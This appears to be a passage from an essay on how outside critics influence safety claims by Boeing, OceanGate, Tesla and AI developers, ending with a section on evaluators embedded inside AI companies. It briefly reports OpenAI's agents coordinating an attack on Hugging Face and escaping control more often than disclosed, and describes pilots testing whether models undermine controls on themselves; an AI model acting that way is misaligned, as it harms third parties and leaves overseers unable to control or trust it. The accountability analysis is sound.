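| Billion-hour claims for software | Published standards and arithmetic | Before any particular accident | Engineers on standards committees | Very high | Few | Answered |
| Horizon | Branch accounts, later Fujitsu's error log | After convictions had begun | Trade press, a funded lawsuit, a TV drama | Very high | Few known | Convictions quashed, evidence rule under review |
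| 737 MAX, between the crashes | FAA directive, union memo, flight-data graphs | After 189 deaths, before 157 more | Pilots' union, in private | High | Many, including the wrong trim system | Answered in private |
| 737 MAX, after the grounding | Leaked details, then official reports | After both crashes | *The Seattle Times*, Congress, regulators | High | Blaming the programmers | Product and rules changed |
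| Titan letter | Marketing and presentations | Five years before the deaths | Nobody | High | Did not identify how the hull would fail | None before the implosion |
| Tesla's 40 percent claim | NHTSA's spreadsheet, after 641 days | While the cars were in use | The firm that sued for it | Low | A biased subset of cars | Answered |
| Tesla's own crash rates | Totals without the underlying records | While the cars were in use | Reuters, two senators | Low in labour, high in publicity | Some mismatched comparisons | Document partly improved |
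| Missing AI safety reports | Whether a report existed | Before any known harm | *Fortune*, rival researchers | Low | Few | Some reports published late |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Safety framework and system card | Five months before the Hugging Face attack | The Midas Project | Possibly a delayed release | Long-range autonomy not proven | Answered |
| AI biology and hacking tests | Scores and partial methods | Before any known harm | Specialist reviewers | Moderate | Cherry-picked examples | Later documents partly improved |
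| Fable 5's hidden restriction | One passage in the card | Within hours of release | Customers, *Wired* | Low | Calling it "sabotage" | Document and product changed |

The last column gives the highest level reached in each case, whoever was responsible. Officials, for example, were mostly responsible for correcting the 737 MAX. Eleven cases, all chosen for their good records, can't support a statistical test, but a clear counterexample can still show that an explanation is incomplete.

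### Better evidence and better credentials

Good evidence doesn't make a company act, but it does make critics more likely to be right. David Lochridge had better evidence than almost any other critic, because he had inspected the Titan himself, but OceanGate fired him. The critics who got Anthropic to change Fable 5 had only a few sentences the company had written. Pilots on PPRuNe blamed the wrong software until a union memo named MCAS, and nobody could explain what was wrong with the 40 percent figure until NHTSA released its spreadsheet.

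Credentials don't explain the difference any better, since leading specialists signed the Titan letter. Gregory Travis, who had never certified an aircraft, reached a far larger audience with an article that blamed the wrong people.

*Rethinking Expertise* (2007), by the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, helps explain why some outside criticism worked. It distinguishes contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work fluently with those who do it. Collins had spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves. He and one of them answered the same written questions, and nine physicists compared the answers. None correctly identified Collins. An outsider can therefore learn enough to ask a specialist good questions, as some aviation reporters and AI bloggers have.

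People without the relevant expertise have to judge a critic by indirect signs such as reputation, qualifications and confidence. Travis had expertise in software and flying, and his best-known admirers also knew software. Neither he nor they had worked on certifying flight controls, so they missed a mistake that avionics engineers spotted within hours. The sub-postmasters, by contrast, knew their own accounts well but had no standing as computer experts, and courts trusted the computer records.

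In *Trust and Technology* (2010), a study of aviation regulation, the sociologist John Downer argued that the FAA cannot check every technical judgement in a new airliner, so it largely assesses the people who make those judgements. This is why it delegates work to the manufacturer's engineers. It also makes regulators especially hard for strangers to persuade, even with a good argument, because the agency would have to assess the argument itself. Downer's account fits the MAX redesign, in which the FAA's own advisory board had far more influence than the public commenters, although the board also had much better information.

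### Promises, publicity and the price of refusing

A written promise makes a breach easy to prove. Google and xAI published their late reports after critics pointed out that the reports were missing. OpenAI had also made a written commitment before it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and a new state law required the company to keep it. OpenAI told critics that the wording was ambiguous and left the model on sale. Anthropic had never promised not to weaken Fable 5's answers to AI researchers, but it backed down when critics objected.

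Press coverage didn't settle matters either. *Computer Weekly* reported on seven sub-postmasters in 2009, but a judge did not rule on Horizon until 2019. Tesla was still using its mismatched airbag comparison when Reuters published its investigation, despite years of criticism. The Titan letter shows that keeping a warning secret can make it fail, but publishing the letter would not have guaranteed its success.

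Legal power is slow and expensive to use, but it has helped, mostly by producing evidence such as Fujitsu's error log, NHTSA's spreadsheet and OpenAI's admission that it had lost control of its agents far more often than it had disclosed.

The ease of a fix does not fully explain whether a company makes it. Anthropic already had visible restrictions for other subjects, which made the Fable 5 reversal easier and may help explain its speed. But Tesla could correct its airbag comparison at almost no cost and hasn't, presumably because it would lose a striking number. Boeing paid for a very expensive redesign once regulators had grounded its aircraft.

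Companies seem to change when refusing would be worse for them than changing. Critics have influence when they can make refusing worse, or persuade a customer, regulator or court to do so. Anthropic faced angry customers and had an easy fix. OceanGate faced expensive tests, and its customers and regulators had never seen the letter. It would be easy to make this explanation fit any outcome by guessing afterwards how bad each choice would have been for the company. But it does imply a testable prediction, that Tesla will keep its comparison until the Federal Trade Commission, a court or a large group of buyers makes keeping it worse for the company than dropping it.

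The explanation also leaves out timing. Boeing was already changing the MAX's software when the second crash happened.

### Measuring the effect of public criticism

Researchers have compared companies that critics named with companies they left out. These comparisons give some evidence of what companies would have done if nobody had complained, which case studies can't show.

In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested facial-analysis software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product was called Face++. They ran each product on photographs of African and European members of parliament and counted how often it got the person's sex wrong. Their study, *Gender Shades*, named the companies and reported that the products did worst on women with darker skin. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added Amazon and Kairos,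 which the first audit had not named.

Within seven months of the original audit, all three named companies had released new versions, with error rates for darker-skinned women 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower than before. The table shows the difference between each product's highest and lowest group error rates.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
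| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 points |

This is good evidence that naming companies works, but it didn't come from an experiment. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved just as much from a worse starting point. Buolamwini also had an interest in finding that her own audit had worked. Still, IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their improvements, an acknowledgment that most critics of safety documents never get.

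IBM reported a 3.46 percent error rate for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97 percent in their repeat audit. IBM had counted only the answers to which its software gave a confidence score of at least 99 percent. As with Tesla's crashes, the company's choice of what to count changed the result.

It may have helped that the auditors warned the companies privately before publishing their findings. They sent the companies an anonymised version on December 19, 2017, and *The New York Times* covered the named results on February 9, 2018. IBM released its new version on February 23, the day before the auditors presented their paper at a conference. Security researchers use a similar procedure for software flaws. They warn the company privately and set a date for publication. The signatories of the Titan letter sent only a private warning.

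Later work found that the improvement did not extend to every task. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) tested products on photographs of 80 celebrities in October 2019. Earlier audits had named Microsoft and Amazon for their errors in classifying sex, and their gaps between groups on that task had fallen to 0.25 and 0.5 points. Clarifai, which no audit had named, had a gap of 19.1 points. But when the products estimated age, Microsoft's and Amazon's gaps were both about 29 points. Raji and colleagues suggested that companies might fix only the tasks on which they had been publicly audited. The exact figures are uncertain because each group had only 20 celebrities, but the difference between the gaps on the two tasks is large enough to be hard to dismiss.

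AI companies may fix the specific problem a critic points out in a system card and change nothing else. OpenAI added expert scores to a test after Luca Righetti pointed out that they were missing, but its later cards still didn't explain what combination of scores would have changed its conclusion. A critic who asks for one specific correction has a better chance of getting it.

Economists have studied more cases in software security. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) compared how quickly companies patched security flaws that were publicly known and flaws that were not. They estimated that disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to patch a flaw at any given moment. If that chance stays constant over time, a flaw that would typically take 50 days to fix in secret would take about 20 once it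 was public.

Publicly and privately reported flaws are hard to compare because people don't choose at random which flaws to publish. A blog post, *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), reexamined data from 2001 to 2003 that the economists had made available. In the raw figures, companies took longer to fix the flaws that were public. The blogger argued that this was because people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and companies fix those first.

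After adjusting for severity and other factors, the blogger concluded that private reporting made patches take about 35 percent longer. That conclusion is doubtful because the average effect of private reporting was positive, and in this type of model a positive coefficient means that patches arrive sooner. Unless the post describes the variable the wrong way round, its model therefore suggests that private reporting sped up patches. The model also fitted the data poorly, so the post is more useful as a warning about raw comparisons than as evidence for either side.

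Even if Arora and colleagues are right, their result may not carry over to safety documents. Publishing a security flaw tells attackers about it, so the company has to fix it quickly. Pointing out that Tesla chose the wrong comparison group doesn't help attackers, so the company may be under less pressure to respond.

### The case against outside critics

Engineers at these companies have good reasons to be impatient with outside criticism. Outsiders seldom know what the company has already tried and rejected. One commenter on the MAX rule proposed a change that would have restored the original fault, and even Ladkin misjudged the early data from the Ethiopian crash. If regulators had to investigate every such suggestion, they would have less time for the important ones.

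The famous successes also make critics look more reliable than they are. Suppose 1,000 designs go on sale and 10 of them have a fatal flaw. Critics warn about 8 of those 10, but also about 99 of the 990 sound designs. After each disaster, journalists would usually find that somebody had predicted it, but only 8 of the 107 warnings, about 7 percent, would have been right.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Downer gives another reason for caution in an article about a Boeing 737 that lost part of its roof in flight in 1988. He argued that some accidents happen because engineers held a reasonable belief that turned out to be false. Warning signs are easy to recognise once everyone knows which belief was wrong.

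Even so, a warning that is right 7 percent of the time can be worth checking. A check that reliably finds the flaw is worthwhile if it costs less than about 7 percent of the harm it would prevent. That would rarely justify grounding an airliner because of a forum post, and the FAA had some reason to ignore the poster who asked for it. But many of the better critics asked for much less. The Titan signatories wanted witnessed tests, a PPRuNe poster suggested a simulator trial, and Reed and colleagues asked AI companies for an example of results that would make the companies more worried. A company that had good context could answer such requests by sharing it.

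Outsiders also correct one another, though not consistently. The researchers who noticed the missing GPT-5.4 Pro card corrected their post after readers commented, but Schneier left his praise of Travis's article in place.

The most worrying objection is that critics punish companies for being honest. Readers found Fable 5's restriction because Anthropic had described it, and the Midas Project based much of its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex on a note in OpenAI's own system card. A company that publishes less gives reviewers less to object to, and an executive who has been through a week of such criticism may well learn to publish less.

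The evidence that criticism makes companies disclose less is mixed so far. Anthropic's next card, three months after the uproar, was still very long, and Tesla gave more detail in 2025 after years of criticism. However, Tesla still blacks out its crash descriptions, and Anthropic complied with California's law using a less detailed framework than its main one.

Publishing little does not protect a company when outsiders can test its product. Amazon had released no system card for its facial-analysis software, but Raji and Buolamwini found by using it that it was less accurate for some groups of people. Critics can also count omissions against a company, as reviewers do when they score reports against a checklist. California has gone further and required a report for each new frontier model. But a company can still gain by saying less when outsiders can't test what it claims, as when drivers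 are given a fleet-wide crash rate or an AI model has not been released.

### Volunteers, lawsuits and dismissals

Much of this work has depended on very few people. Peter Neumann moderated every issue of RISKS for four decades, and the digest stopped when he died. In 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman believed his website was more or less the only analysis of AI companies' dangerous-capability tests. Volunteers can also face unexpected demands, as Peter Lemme did when a grand jury subpoenaed his records.

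Professional evaluators have much more money than volunteers. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, which could pay for the kind of testing that the GPT-5.4 Pro researchers did by accident for $6,000. But salaried evaluators examine what their organisation has chosen to study, while a volunteer may spend a weekend on an odd footnote in a document nobody else has read.

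Outside testers also take legal risks, since they may break a company's terms of service or, in the United States, be sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. None of the AI companies appears to have sued anyone for criticising a system card. The legal threat has been more serious for insiders, as OceanGate's lawsuit against Lochridge showed, and outside critics often rely on insiders for their facts. Dominic Gates could describe Boeing's safety assessment only because current and former engineers talked to him anonymously.

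On October 1, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to conduct an independent inquiry. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager. A week after the report, the three published a four-page letter about their dismissals, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

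OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details.

The three gave different accounts of why OpenAI had fired them. Korbak said the company had told him, verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and its IT department had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In the letter, they wrote that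 Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from documents before sharing them. They also denied leaking to *The Information* concerns about whether OpenAI could monitor its Astra model, the subject of an article it had published in September.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and a general statement about trust doesn't answer Korbak's specific account. A company that handles dangerous technology has to protect confidential material, and it would be entitled to dismiss people who mishandled it, whatever their views on safety. Whoever is right, an employee who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it, and may decide it is safest to tell outside evaluators as little as possible.

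The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or restricting what outside auditors could see. OpenAI didn't end that work, and in November it signed an agreement for METR to work inside the company.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argued for such arrangements in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outside evaluators had usually received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo pointed out that a model can do harm inside the company long before then, and that many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. It argued that testing the final version could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, because they arose much earlier.

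Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff now had access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Sam Altman had promised on September 12 that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access.

OpenAI's arrangement is more limited. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, it named four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months. They will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors,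 covering four topics:

- whether training rewards such behaviour
- whether tests can provoke it
- whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally
- whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it

Transluce has six weeks to review the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Outside evaluators such as METR can see evidence that isn't in a system card. For *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers part of an Anthropic risk report, METR had five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark where this private evidence influenced its conclusions, so readers can tell which conclusions depend on it even though they can't check it. An earlier review (METR, 2025)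 also drew on interviews with key employees.

The evaluators are only partly independent of the companies. METR takes no payment for this work, unlike the Boeing employees who certified aircraft on the FAA's behalf, but it relies on the companies for access to models and free computing credit. Its website lists 15 evaluation reports on particular models, 12 of them produced in partnership with a developer. The other three cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download. If a company that keeps its models private disliked METR's conclusions, it could invite another evaluator next time, a risk that a regulator's bank examiners don't face.

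Outside evaluators have not always disclosed how they were chosen and paid. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports, seven of which came from METR, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute. All seven got zero for this kind of disclosure, and the few points awarded for it went to reports by developers.

The new agreements may improve on this. Apollo considered it essential to have the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". The public soon heard about those limits. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), published on December 4, reported Apollo as saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether the models can act against users, or whether the safeguards would detect this.

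Informal critics had already used the published terms. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared them with Altman's September pledge and concluded that they fell short of employee-level access. He noticed that OpenAI had presented the scheme as fulfilling a different commitment, made under an agreement with the White House, and had not mentioned the pledge. He also thought the four assessors were well chosen and gave OpenAI credit for acting voluntarily. Comparing a promise with what the company did is a familiar method, and Mowshowitz needed no access to use it.

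Embedded evaluators will probably supply informal critics with evidence more than they will replace them. An evaluator with an agreed scope has little reason to look outside it. METR and the AI Security Institute both tested the model behind Fable 5 before its release, but the objections to the hidden restriction came from ordinary readers, because it affected them. Careful reading alone would not have revealed how OpenAI's agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face. METR's investigators learned that from internal records and published it in August, and outsiders have been arguing about their report since.

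A system card's statement that METR had staff on site could reassure readers too soon if they don't ask what those staff were allowed to see. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic's summary of METR's findings was already more reassuring than METR's own words. Readers only had to read both passages to compare them, but hardly anyone outside a small circle of specialists did.
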